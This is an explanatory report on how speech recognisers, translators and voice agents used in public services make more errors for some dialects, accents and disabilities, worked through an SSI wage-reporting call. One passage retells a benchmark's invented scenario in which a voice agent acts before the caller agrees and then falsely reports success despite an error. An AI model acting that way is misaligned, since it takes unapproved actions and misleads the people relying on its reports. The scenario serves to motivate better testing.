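# Unequal error rates of AI intermediaries and unequal exposure to automated decisions

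## How a request passes through an AI intermediary

An AI intermediary is a system that takes in, transcribes, translates or answers a person's request before, or instead of, a member of staff. Examples include the speech recogniser on a benefits line, the translation app at a clinic desk and the chatbot on a housing office's website. Engineers often call this part of a service the front end. AI intermediaries make more mistakes with some dialects, languages and disabilities than with others, and services send some groups of people to them far more often than others. The harm those mistakes do depends on the rest of the pipeline, meaning the chain of automated and human steps from a person's request to the service or decision they receive.

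### One phone call, step by step

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a US benefit for people with low incomes and few resources who are 65 or older, blind or disabled. The payment depends on earnings, so recipients who work must report their wages, usually every month. They can do this by speaking to an automated phone line. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs the programme, first piloted the line in 2003, and its *SSI SPOTLIGHT ON ELECTRONIC WAGE REPORTING TOOLS* (2026) still lists it. Suppose a woman with a part-time job earned $415 last month, more than the month before, and phones the line to report it.

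The phone line first has to pick up her voice over other noise in the room, and the SSA warns in its guide that "background noise may cause the report to fail". Software also has to work out when she has finished talking, often from the length of a silence. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, points out that the usual assumptions about pauses do not fit everyone. If a caller stops mid-sentence to find a word, the software can cut off the rest of the sentence, even if the recogniser would have transcribed it perfectly.

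A speech recogniser then transcribes the call, picking the words that best fit the sound and the patterns in its training data. Several written versions can fit the same stretch of sound, as Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* for software that writes up medical visits. Every later stage works from the version the recogniser chose, with no access to the conversation itself. If the caller's "four hundred fifteen" is transcribed as "four hundred fifty", nothing in those words shows the mistake.

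If she speaks Spanish and the office works in English, the transcript then goes through machine translation, along with its mistakes. The SSA's second pilot, in 2006, had no translation step because staff could recruit only English speakers.

Software then extracts the facts that the office needs, such as an amount, a month and a wage earner. This is simple on the wage line because callers add up their pay stubs beforehand and speak a single dollar figure, according to the Social Security Administration's staff instructions, *Monthly Wage Reporting* (2024). A system that lets people talk freely has to find the figure in a sentence that may also mention last month's wages or a husband's.

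The office also has to establish who is calling, and the wage line did this before asking for the amount. Callers in the 2006 pilot gave their Social Security number, name and date of birth, and the SSA checked all three against its records. The SSA Office of Quality Performance's *Supplemental Security Income Second Telephone Monthly Wage Reporting Pilot Evaluation* (2007) reports that 394 of 548 volunteers, about 72 percent, got through at least once. Names caused the most trouble. The vendor's software did not recognise unusual ones, and local offices reported that some of the people it failed had an accent or a speech impediment. The evaluation gives no pass rates by accent or disability, so it suggests a problem but does not measure any difference between groups, and the software is now two decades old. This kind of failure is easy to miss because when a caller cannot get past the name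 check, her wage is missing from the record rather than wrong.

What happens to the $450 depends on whether the office applies a rule or a model. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service (2025), which is responsible for federal food benefits, distinguishes software robots that follow rules without discretion from AI that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The SSA applies a rule to SSI wages. It excludes the first $65 of a month's earnings (up to $85 for people with no unearned income), according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Supplemental Security Income Telephone Wage Reporting* (2014). With the $65 exclusion, $385 remains instead of the correct $350, because the rule doesn't detect or remove the $35 error in the reported wages.

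The decision is a new payment amount. Wages that people report by phone post to the benefit record automatically. The SSA sends a receipt and, if the payment will change, a notice that explains the change and the right to appeal. It must send that notice before it cuts a payment, because the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that people on public assistance are entitled to advance warning. Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that even slightly different income figures on two aid applications can push eligible people out of a programme.

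In this example, correct service is the payment the woman would have received if the office had understood "$415" and applied its own rules properly. That payment may well be lower than last month's, because correct service means the right outcome under the service's rules, even if the caller hoped for a different one.

### What each system does

A speech recogniser turns speech into text, and a machine translator turns one language into another. A chatbot answers typed or spoken questions. Some chatbots choose from prepared replies, while others use a language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations.

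John McGing, a former Social Security Administration employee, called the agency on his son's behalf with a complicated question about avoiding overpayments. KFF Health News reported that an AI chatbot answered the call and gave canned answers to generic questions. Pressing keys did nothing, and McGing reached an agent only when the bot, in his words, "glitched or whatever". A working hand-over, which passes a request from the automated system to a person when the user asks or the system's own rule requires it, would have got him to an agent sooner.

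*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a voice agent as a system that receives speech, keeps track of the conversation or task, selects a response or action, and produces speech or some other observable result. Besides answering, it might reschedule a delivery or update a record. Most voice agents are cascades of three parts: a speech recogniser, a language model that selects the response or action, and a synthesiser that turns the reply into speech.

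*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented call that goes wrong in this arrangement. A caller wants to move a parcel delivery, and the speech recogniser gets one digit of the tracking number wrong. The language model chooses the right operation but sends it with the wrong number, before the caller has agreed to the new date. It gets an error back, yet produces a reply telling the caller that everything is confirmed. A test that checked only whether the model had chosen the right operation would count that call as a success. Mishra and colleagues work at Smallest AI, a company in the voice business, and have an interest in the test they propose, but the point does not depend on their test.

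A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without a separate transcript in between, so it can keep information, such as tone of voice, that a plain transcript loses. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* offers this design alongside the stage-by-stage cascade and a third design, in which a voice model holds the conversation while a separate system does the reasoning. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from September 2026, describes a model of the third type that can take in and produce speech at the same time and works over telephone lines.

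Removing the transcript avoids some of the recogniser's mistakes, but the model can still get words wrong. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compared the two designs on noisy recordings. The cascade transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down" and then predicted the wrong action. The direct speech model could often recover what the speaker wanted in cases like this, but in another example it got the general request right and replaced the word "rap" with "rock". These are a few chosen examples from small models, so they are weak evidence of how often either error happens, but on a wage line it is essential to get the exact value right.

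Some models that take in speech directly may, in effect, still transcribe it before reasoning about it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that one such model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like a matched transcribe-then-reason cascade, while another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently. The cascades did better in background noise.

A voice agent's design affects how it handles garbled speech. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, explicitly instructs cascades to treat nonsensical text as a probable transcription error and ask the caller again. It omits this instruction for speech-to-speech models, on the grounds that they have no upstream transcript that could contain errors. The "rap" and "rock" example suggests that these models would also benefit from a similar instruction.

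### Counting wrong words

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is word error rate (WER). To get it, a tester compares the transcript with what the person really said, counts the words that the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted, and divides by the number of words spoken:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose the SSI caller says ten words: "My hours did not go up this month at work." The recogniser outputs "My hour did not just go up this month work." It has substituted "hour" for "hours", inserted "just" and deleted "at". That makes three errors in ten words, a WER of 30 percent. (Because insertions count, a bad enough transcript can score above 100 percent.)

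Now compare two better transcripts of the same sentence.

| Transcript | Error | WER | What the office learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| My hour did not go up this month at work | "hours" became "hour" | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | Her hours did not rise |
| My hours did go up this month at work | "not" is missing | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | Her hours rose |

The transcripts have identical scores, but the second reverses the meaning. The clumsy 30 percent version was safer than the second, since readers would still understand that her hours had not changed. WER weights every word equally, but "not", digits and names matter a great deal to a benefits office.

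A perfect transcription score doesn't rule out errors, because a later step can also drop a "not". Kuhn describes AI-written medical notes that record a symptom as present when the patient denied it, and attributes this error to the step that writes the note from the transcript.

An average can also hide which speakers bear the errors, which is why Lin and colleagues call for results by group. If nine-tenths of the words in a test come from speakers with a WER of 5 percent and one-tenth from speakers with a WER of 25 percent, the overall WER is 7 percent. That seems low, but it is higher than the first group's rate and far below the second's.

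### Dialects, accents and languages

A dialect is a variety of a language, shared by a region or community, with its own pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar. An accent is pronunciation alone, and everybody has one. African American English (AAE), which some studies call AAVE, is a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Like every dialect, it has rules that affect meaning. "She be working Saturdays" means that she usually works on Saturdays, while "she working" describes what she is doing now. If a speech recogniser or a clerk changes the first sentence to "she is working Saturday", it describes a single shift instead of a regular job, and a benefits office would have incorrect information about her income.

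A dialect is not a faulty attempt at the standard language. Lin and colleagues trace the belief that it is to standard language ideology, the social norm that treats dominant varieties such as General American English as correct and others, such as African American English (AAE), as improper. The norm affects software through training recordings, which favour prestigious varieties. A speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with AAE is therefore failing at a form of English that its speakers use correctly.

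A low-resource language has little text or recorded speech available for training AI systems, though it may have millions of speakers. Limited English proficiency (LEP) is the US legal and medical term for speaking, reading or understanding English less than very well. People with LEP don't necessarily speak a low-resource language. Many speak Spanish, for which training material is abundant. A strong accent is also not a sign of LEP, since many people who have one have no difficulty with English.

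### Unequal errors, unequal exposure

Exposure measures how often members of a group have to use an automated system. It is the share of the group's requests that the system handles without a person, and it is separate from the system's error rate for that group.

Unequal error rates and unequal exposure can each occur without the other. If an office had staff answer its English line and a bot answer its Spanish one, Spanish speakers would bear all of the bot's mistakes, even if it were as accurate in Spanish as in English. If another office put every caller through the same speech recogniser, exposure would be equal, but AAE speakers would meet twice as many errors if the recogniser went wrong twice as often with them. Where a group has both the higher error rate and the higher exposure, the two compound.

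Low exposure to an automated system can also mean missing its benefits. The 2006 pilot excluded people with little English from the automated line, which the Social Security Administration (SSA) promotes as a way to save time and avoid a call, visit or letter to the local office. Some local offices wanted permission to recruit Spanish speakers, though the reason they gave was that fewer exclusions would let them sign up more people. The effect of exposure also depends on whether callers can bypass the machine. SSA staff may not refuse wage reports that arrive by post or other means, so a caller who fails on the automated line can still phone the local office. McGing had no such choice at the start of his call. The exposure measure also leaves out requests that fail with the machine and end with a clerk, although the caller has already spent time on the failed attempt.

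Repair means noticing and correcting a front-end mistake before it affects the outcome. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the moment when a provisional interpretation becomes a stored record, a plan or a request that the system can carry out. Before that moment, repair may take one word. In the 2006 pilot, the line played back each answer and asked whether it was correct, so a caller who heard "four hundred fifty" could say no if that was wrong.

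Playing back a caller's answer for confirmation can miss spelling errors. Callers to the Social Security Administration (SSA) whose names have more than one spelling confirmed the name they heard, then failed the identity check because the system had the wrong spelling, which sounded the same as the right one. The SSA had the system spell the names aloud as well.

An error is harder to fix after the wage has posted. The SSA compares its records with other databases, but under the 2024 instructions an over-recorded wage triggers an alert for a recipient only when the excess passes $250 in a quarter in one comparison, or $1,000 in a year in another. If the line added $35 to the woman's wages every month, the excess would be $105 a quarter and $420 a year, too little to trigger either alert. Staff might still catch the error if they asked for her pay stubs at a periodic review. Otherwise she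 would have to catch it herself by comparing the receipt with her pay stubs, which is harder for someone who reads little English. If nobody notices in time, the mistake is a silent error, and she keeps receiving the wrong payment.

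## Speech recognition across dialects and accents

On a phone line, a caller's dialect first matters when a speech recogniser transcribes the call. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) describes the three parts of a traditional recogniser. An acoustic model identifies the speech sounds in the audio, a pronunciation model matches those sounds to written characters, and a language model estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Newer "end-to-end" recognisers merge the three into one neural network trained on recordings paired with transcripts. With either design, a dialect can differ from the training data in its sounds and wording.

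Many English speakers, including many speakers of African American English (AAE), drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" comes out as "tes". Some pronounce "pen" like "pin". If few people in the training recordings talk this way, the recogniser has little evidence linking the sound to the right word and may output another one. (Speech-to-speech models also learn from recordings, so skipping the transcript does not remove the problem.)

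Grammar causes a different kind of error. AAE speakers can leave out "is" or "are" in the present tense, as in "he a pastor", and a language model trained mostly on standard English gives that sequence a low probability. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model treats as reasonable continuations at each point:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word, given the words before it)

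Perplexity is higher when a language model gives the words in a text lower probabilities. If it gave every word a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) reports that the language model GPT-2 had a perplexity of 67 for "he's a pastor" and 305 for "he a pastor", and of 20 for "where are they from" and 570 for "where they from". When the audio is unclear, a recogniser can therefore choose the standard wording even though the speaker said something else.

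When a speech recogniser inserts an "is" that a speaker of African American English (AAE) left out, the meaning seldom changes, but dropping a habitual "be", as in "she be working Saturdays", does change it. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Martin and Tang in which recognisers from Google and Mozilla made more errors on habitual "be", and on the words around it, than on other uses of "be". For example, a recogniser can turn "be comin'" into "became", which makes a regular event look finished. Mojarad and Tang also cite estimates that AAE makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in open text collections for training language models. Common quality filters worsen the shortage because they remove AAE more often than mainstream American English.

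### The 2020 audit

Most later work starts from the audit by Koenecke and colleagues. They ran speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. Human experts had already transcribed the interviews, which totalled 19.8 hours. The audit used 2,141 snippets from each group, averaging 17 seconds and matched by the speaker's age and gender and by the snippet's length.

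The average word error rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser was the most accurate (0.27 and 0.15) and Apple's the least (0.45 and 0.23), but all five had error rates nearly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. Black men had the highest error rate, at 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women.

The averages understate how often transcripts were unusable. If a WER above 0.5 counts as unusable, the system failed on 23 percent of Black speakers' snippets, compared with 1.6 percent of white speakers'. For a public service, the rate of unusable transcripts may matter more than the average error rate, because a clerk can often work around a few wrong words but can do little with a transcript that is mostly wrong.

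Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap between Black and white speakers came mainly from the acoustic models, probably because the training audio included too few Black speakers. Vocabulary could not explain the gap, because 98 to 99 percent of the words that each group spoke appeared somewhere in the recognisers' output. To separate pronunciation from wording, the researchers compared 206 matched phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. The error rate on these identical phrases was still about twice as high for Black speakers (0.13 against 0.07 on Microsoft's system, 0.28 against 0.12 on Apple's).

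This is strong evidence that pronunciation alone can double the error rate, but much weaker evidence that grammar makes no difference, because a phrase that people in both groups happened to say is unlikely to contain grammar specific to AAE. Grammar also had little chance to affect the averages. The 150 snippets that a linguist coded by hand had an average of 3.5 AAE pronunciation features and only 0.5 AAE grammar features each.

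Geography also complicates the comparison, because all the white speakers came from California and all the Black speakers from the eastern US. But in Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few AAE features, their median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 and 0.15 at the two Californian sites. In Princeville, North Carolina, where AAE features were four times as dense, the median was 0.38. This fits an explanation based on dialect, although the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape, which may have made them harder to transcribe.

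### Testing pronunciation and grammar separately

Comparing speakers from a single region gets around the geographical problem. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, used recordings of 16 people from Washington State, four from each of four communities. One of these was the Yakama, a Native American nation. Everyone read single words in the frame "write ___ today", so grammar could not vary. The researchers tested four commercial recognisers in 2022, with these error rates:

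| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX (Mexican American) | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

Amazon's error rate for African American speakers was lower than any other company's rate for white speakers. For African American speakers in this test, the choice of recogniser mattered more than the racial gap within any one recogniser.

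Scott and colleagues also checked whether errors coincided with eleven features of pronunciation, and vowels stood out. For example, recognisers turned "caught" into "cot" when the speaker pronounced the two words differently. But for African American speakers on Apple's system, the three features with published counts coincided with only 13 of 1,854 errors, too few to support the paper's conclusion that vowels drive the disparity. The simpler finding that a gap remained when region and wording were the same is more convincing, though four speakers per group are too few to establish the size of the gap.

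Mojarad and Tang instead studied natural conversation, where both pronunciation and grammar vary. They ran five open recognisers on 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 African American speakers, looking at two features: reduced consonant clusters ("tes" for "test") and missing "is" or "are". On all five systems, utterances missing the verb had a WER 10 to 14 points higher than those with it. Words with a reduced cluster were less likely to be recognised correctly, but the reduction raised the WER of the whole utterance by at most about three points, and this effect disappeared on four of the five systems when each utterance was counted only once. When both features occurred together, their effects added up but did not amplify each other.

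Grammar seems to matter more than the 2020 audit suggested, at least in the utterances where it differs. Some of the 10 to 14 points may come from harmless errors, though. If someone says "they almost alike" and the recogniser outputs "they are almost alike", the WER is 33 percent even though the meaning is intact. The figure for clusters may be too low, because software decided which clusters the speakers had reduced. It agreed with one annotator on 64 percent of cases and with another on only 41 percent, and wrong labels would make a real difference look smaller.

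All five recognisers were small or old by current standards, with overall WERs between 28.5 and 56.4 percent. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall, but the penalty for a missing verb did not reliably shrink. In one pair, it rose from 9.7 points for the version trained on 250 hours of speech to 13.6 points for the version trained on 2,500. Adding recordings of the neglected dialect may not be enough to remove the disparity. Mojarad and Tang cite work on Irish in which a recogniser trained on a balanced mix of dialects still performed unequally across them.

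### Which words are lost

Harrington and colleagues examined by hand the errors made by CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, because an error rate does not show which words the software gets wrong. Their speakers were 13 young men from the English cities of Bradford and Leicester, all with non-standard accents and most from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds. Each contributed five minutes of conversation, recorded in a quiet room with a good microphone.

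The speech recognition system made 1,341 errors, equal to about 10 percent of the transcripts. This is not a standard word error rate, because the researchers counted a replaced phrase as a single error. The system replaced and omitted pronouns more often than any other type of word. It transcribed names inconsistently. "Bradford" was right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13, while "Eccleshill" became "a cool little" and "Gurmukhi", the script of Punjabi, became "good monkey". Eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words, was missing from one transcript. A benefits office would need some of these words, since a pronoun can show whose wages a caller means and a place name may be part of an address.

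Nearly nine in ten substitutions changed the meaning. About half made no sense in context, so an attentive reader might catch them. The more troublesome ones made sense and sounded like what the man had said, but meant something else, such as "I didn't look at that" for "I did look at that". These made up 26.5 percent of the substitutions, or about three per minute of speech. The recogniser also produced words for 57 of 69 stretches of speech that the researchers could not make out.

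The study had no speakers with a standard accent, so it cannot measure the gap in error rates between standard and other accents. An earlier study by Harrington (2023) compared speakers of West Yorkshire English and standard southern English. Most errors were substitutions for the West Yorkshire speakers and deletions for the standard southern speakers. Two groups with the same word error rate could therefore get transcripts with different kinds of errors.

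Conversations between nurses and patients at home are much harder to transcribe. For *Decoding disparities* (2024), Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues recorded home visits in New York City and tested recognisers on the patients' speech. Amazon's general-purpose system had a median WER of 50 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for white patients. Amazon's medical version did worse for both groups, with medians of 54 and 37 percent. Whisper's medians were 75 and 72 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whisper had the smallest gap, but it transcribed Black patients less accurately than either Amazon system did.

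The transcripts from Amazon's general system also contained too few negating words such as "not", mainly in the speech of Black patients. Mean WER was highest for short utterances, at 86 percent for those under five words, compared with 37 percent for those over eleven. Zolnoori and colleagues attribute the high rate for short utterances mainly to software that assigned words to the wrong speaker, so that rate may not apply to a phone line with a single caller.

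The researchers recorded 35 Black and white patients but scored only the ten longest recordings, five from each group. With a sample this small, one or two patients whose illness affected their speech could account for much of the difference.

### Spanish captions and second-language accents

Spanish is an official language in 21 countries, but YouTube offers only one option for automatic Spanish captions. In *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, Jimenez and Kern (2026) uploaded almost six and a half hours of speech by 278 people and compared the captions with human transcripts. The word error rate ranged from 16 percent for Puerto Rican speakers to 24 percent for Argentinians. It was 18 percent for Mexicans, 20 percent for Peruvians, and 22 percent for Chileans, Colombians and Venezuelans. The rate was almost the same for women (20 percent) and men (21 percent).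 Jimenez and Kern cite Tatman's 2017 test of YouTube's English captions, which found rates of 51 percent for women and 37 percent for men.

Dialect may not explain the differences between countries. The Puerto Rican result is based on five women. The Mexican speech came from TEDx talks, while the other speakers mostly worked from prepared sentences. Country also no longer had a significant effect once Jimenez and Kern included the loudness of the recordings in their statistical model, so quiet recordings could explain much of the apparent dialect gap.

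Among people who learned English as a second language, speech recognisers tend to make more errors for those whose first language is more distant from English. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) tested four open recognisers on six collections of English speech and scored each first language by its distance from English. Distance explained between 1 and 56 percent of the variation in errors, depending on the collection and the recogniser, so knowing a person's first language is sometimes little help in predicting errors.

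On one collection, Fair-Speech, the pattern reversed, and errors fell as distance grew. All its speakers were living in the United States when they took part, and many may have picked up American pronunciation. When Cheng and colleagues asked four listeners to tell the native speakers from the others, the listeners were right only 59 percent of the time. The native speakers presumably also include many Black Americans, for whom recognisers do worse on this collection.

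### Has the gap narrowed?

A gap between two groups can shrink in percentage points and grow as a ratio. Suppose an old recogniser has a WER of 20 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B, and its replacement has 3 and 12 percent. If both groups speak the same number of words, the results are:

| Recogniser | Group A | Group B | Absolute gap | Ratio | B's share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
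| Old | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 | 67% |
| New | 3% | 12% | 9 points | 4.0 | 80% |

Group B's error rate has fallen from 40 to 12 errors per hundred words, but group A improved faster, and B's rate is now four times A's. The absolute gap between the two rates is the better guide to how much extra trouble a caller from group B will have, while the ratio shows how unevenly the remaining errors are split between the groups.

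*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares nine speech recognisers from three generations on the Fair-Speech dataset. Wav2Vec2, from the oldest generation, had a word error rate of 41.6 percent for Black speakers and 32.15 percent for all speakers. Qwen3-1.7B, from the newest generation, which uses a large language model to produce the transcript, had rates of 8.5 and 4.73 percent. The gap between Black speakers and the average was therefore smaller with the newer system, at about 4 points instead of 9, but Black speakers' error rate rose from 1.3 times the average to 1.8 times.

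Whisper-large-v3, from the middle generation, had the most equal error rates, at 10.25 percent for Black speakers and 9.42 percent for white speakers. It was the only one of the nine models without a statistically significant gap between the two groups. Qwen3 transcribed Black speakers more accurately than Whisper-large-v3 did, but with a larger accuracy gap between them and everyone else. Whisper-large-v3 did worse than a smaller Whisper model on Indian accents because it produced text that had no basis in the audio.

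*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* did not find that recognisers built around language models were less fair, even though language models give African American English grammar a low probability. Granite-8B, another recogniser of the newest generation, had the most even results across ethnic groups among the competitive systems.

The gap between Black and white speakers was 16 points in the 2020 audit, 17 on Amazon's general system in the New York homes, 5 in Washington State and less than 1 with Whisper-large-v3 on Fair-Speech. Interviews, nurse visits, word lists and phone recordings are not equally difficult, so the drop could come from differences in the recorded material as much as from the technology.

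Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, avoided this problem by running 16 recognisers, released between 2021 and 2025, on the same eight sets of recordings. Most of the non-standard accents were those of second-language English speakers. For each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish against standard southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented against mainstream US English. The gap narrowed significantly over time on only two of the eight sets, and on the set with the Irish speakers it widened again with each of the last few releases.

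Metzger and colleagues report no ratios, but the ratio must have risen wherever the error rate for the standard accent fell and the absolute gap stayed the same. Error rates for mainstream US English were often close to zero. On Fair-Speech, the absolute gap for Black Americans is smaller with the newest recognisers than with the oldest, but the ratio is not. For many second-language accents, even the absolute gap has not reliably narrowed.

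A newer recogniser can also be worse for some accents. MMS, which Meta released in 2023 to cover many more languages, had a word error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier Whisper model on English spoken with the accent of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Developers can easily miss such failures. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports considered accents at all. A benefits office that switches to a recogniser with a better average score could make its phone line worse for some callers, and it would not find out unless it tested the new system on their accents.

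## Speech recognition and captions for disabled people

Like dialects, some disabilities change how words sound. They can also change the timing of speech, which on a phone line can cause problems before the recogniser has a whole sentence to transcribe.

### Stuttering and long pauses

People who stutter may repeat sounds or words, stretch sounds, or block, which means they try to speak and for a moment nothing comes out. A block produces the same silence as the end of a caller's turn. The software that detects the end of a turn, called an endpointer, estimates how likely it is that the caller has finished, based on the length of the silence and the likelihood that the last word ends a sentence. It stops listening once that estimate passes a threshold.

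*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) measured the effect on Apple's speech system, using recordings of 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter. The standard threshold cuts off about 3 percent of utterances from the general public. It cut off 23.8 percent of theirs, and more than half for seven of the 41. The researchers then raised the threshold to suit different levels of stuttering:

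| Threshold | Utterances cut off | Median wait after the speaker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Tuned for mild stuttering | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Tuned for moderate stuttering | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Tuned for severe stuttering | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

The first step removes most of the cut-offs but delays replies by 1.2 seconds. Callers who never block don't benefit from slower replies, so a service could let people choose the delay. A button that keeps the device listening while it is held down avoids the trade-off. Of 61 people who stutter in the accompanying survey, 27 had a device with such a button, and all 27 found it useful. A phone line could use a key press in the same way.

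Newer voice models have not solved the problem. In *FLEXI* (2025), a test of spoken-dialogue models, all but one of the models took over in about 90 percent of the user's pauses. Some systems now also estimate whether the speaker is mid-thought. *Souffleur* (2026), a prototype display for voice conversations, uses an OpenAI model that does this, but it still starts its reply 0.7 to 1.3 seconds after the speaker finishes. The gain over a simple timer may be small. In a simulation on Turkish speech, *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) found that a timer had to wait 1.38 seconds to interrupt no more than 10 percent of pauses, and that analysing the words saved only a tenth of a second. Neither *Souffleur* nor the Turkish study tested people who stutter. If the SSI caller says "four hundred", blocks, and then says "fifteen", the words before the block already form a complete dollar amount,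 so a system that analyses the words could still treat the answer as finished.

A recogniser can also turn a repeated syllable into an extra word. "A- a- add apples to my grocery list" can come out as "had had balls to my grocery list". Apple's system had an average WER of 4.8 percent for people with a mild stutter, 13.6 percent for a moderate one and 49.2 percent for a severe one. For the 41 people in the table's test, the researchers cut WER from 25.4 to 9.9 percent by penalising extra words, relying more on the language model and deleting fillers and repetitions. The share of misinterpreted commands fell from 10.4 to 5.4 percent. A benefits phone line would need to exempt numbers from these deletions, which could otherwise shorten a Social Security number with two identical digits in a row.

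Those tests date from 2022. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 open recognisers on interviews with people who stutter. It scored each transcript against both the words the person intended and a verbatim record that included every repetition. NVIDIA's Canary had the lowest word error rate on intended words, at 13.85 percent, followed by Whisper large-v3 at 16.13 percent. Another NVIDIA model ranked first on the verbatim record but fifth on intended words, with an error rate of 27.43 percent. A speech therapist may want the verbatim version, but a benefits office needs the intended words and could choose the wrong product from a ranking that doesn't specify which transcript it used.

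### Dysarthria

Dysarthria is slurred, weak or imprecise speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles. It can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive nerve disease. Consonants that normally distinguish words can become hard to tell apart. Training recordings also contain little dysarthric speech.

Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial systems in September 2025. The lowest word error rate was 0.9 percent for mild dysarthria (two speakers), 17.7 percent for moderate (two speakers) and 51.8 percent for severe (four speakers). These figures are rough because there were so few speakers. The test also left out answers of one or two words, such as "yes" and "no", which callers often have to give on automated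 phone lines.

In this test, language models that take in audio did no better on severe dysarthria than conventional recognisers, though they might be expected to work out unclear words from context. GPT-4o sometimes switched to other languages, and instructing it to transcribe the English verbatim lowered its WER on severe dysarthria from 60.1 to 52.9 percent. Telling a model about the speaker's condition seems to help even less. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), one model did equally well with correct and incorrect clinical details, and another gained only slightly from the correct ones.

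### Aphasia and deaf speakers' accents

Aphasia is a language disorder that follows brain injury, often a stroke. People with aphasia may pause for a long time to find a word, abandon a sentence or say a different word from the one they meant. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial services on interviews as part of a community-led audit. The average word error rate (WER) was 7 percent for people without aphasia, 12 percent for those with anomic aphasia (a mild, fluent form), 22 percent for those with Broca's aphasia (short, effortful sentences) and 31 percent for those with global aphasia (the most severe form).

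The transcripts date from October 2023, so today's services may do better. Whisper ranked third of the six on anomic aphasia and last on global aphasia, so the best service for most callers with aphasia could be a poor choice for those with the greatest difficulty. Microsoft's default setting stopped transcribing during long pauses, and the researchers had to switch to a continuous one. If a caller says "husband" but means "brother", even a perfect transcript will contain the wrong word, and only a follow-up question can correct it.

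People who have been deaf from an early age learn to speak while hearing themselves little or not at all, and their consonants, pitch and rhythm may differ from those of hearing speakers. Training recordings contain few such voices, as is also true of some dialects. Recent error rates for deaf speakers are hard to find. None of the speech collections used for the figures in this section was designed to include deaf speakers, and results for dysarthria are a poor substitute because a deaf speaker may have full muscle control and a very consistent accent.

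### Words that nobody said

A speech recogniser can also add whole sentences that nobody said. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews in which people with and without aphasia talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for recordings whose transcripts differed between runs and contained more words than the person had said, then checked them by hand. This method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

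They confirmed invented text in 1.7 percent of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2 percent of the others. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38 percent contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up relative or health condition, or a link to a website. After one speaker's account of a doctor's appointment, Whisper added "What kind of handicap did she have?" A sentence like that could do serious damage in a disability benefits file, and a clerk might not suspect it because it is fluent English.

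Whisper produces text piece by piece, using both the audio and the text so far. When the audio is only silence or faint noise, it provides little information, and the model may add whatever words are likely to follow the earlier text. Recordings of people with aphasia were 41 percent non-vocal on average, compared with 15 percent for people without it. Koenecke and colleagues found that invented text was more likely in recordings with a larger non-vocal share, but the difference within each group was small. Among people with aphasia, recordings with invented text were 42.4 percent non-vocal on average, and those without it were 40.6 percent. Pauses are a plausible trigger, but they don't predict very well which recordings will contain invented text.

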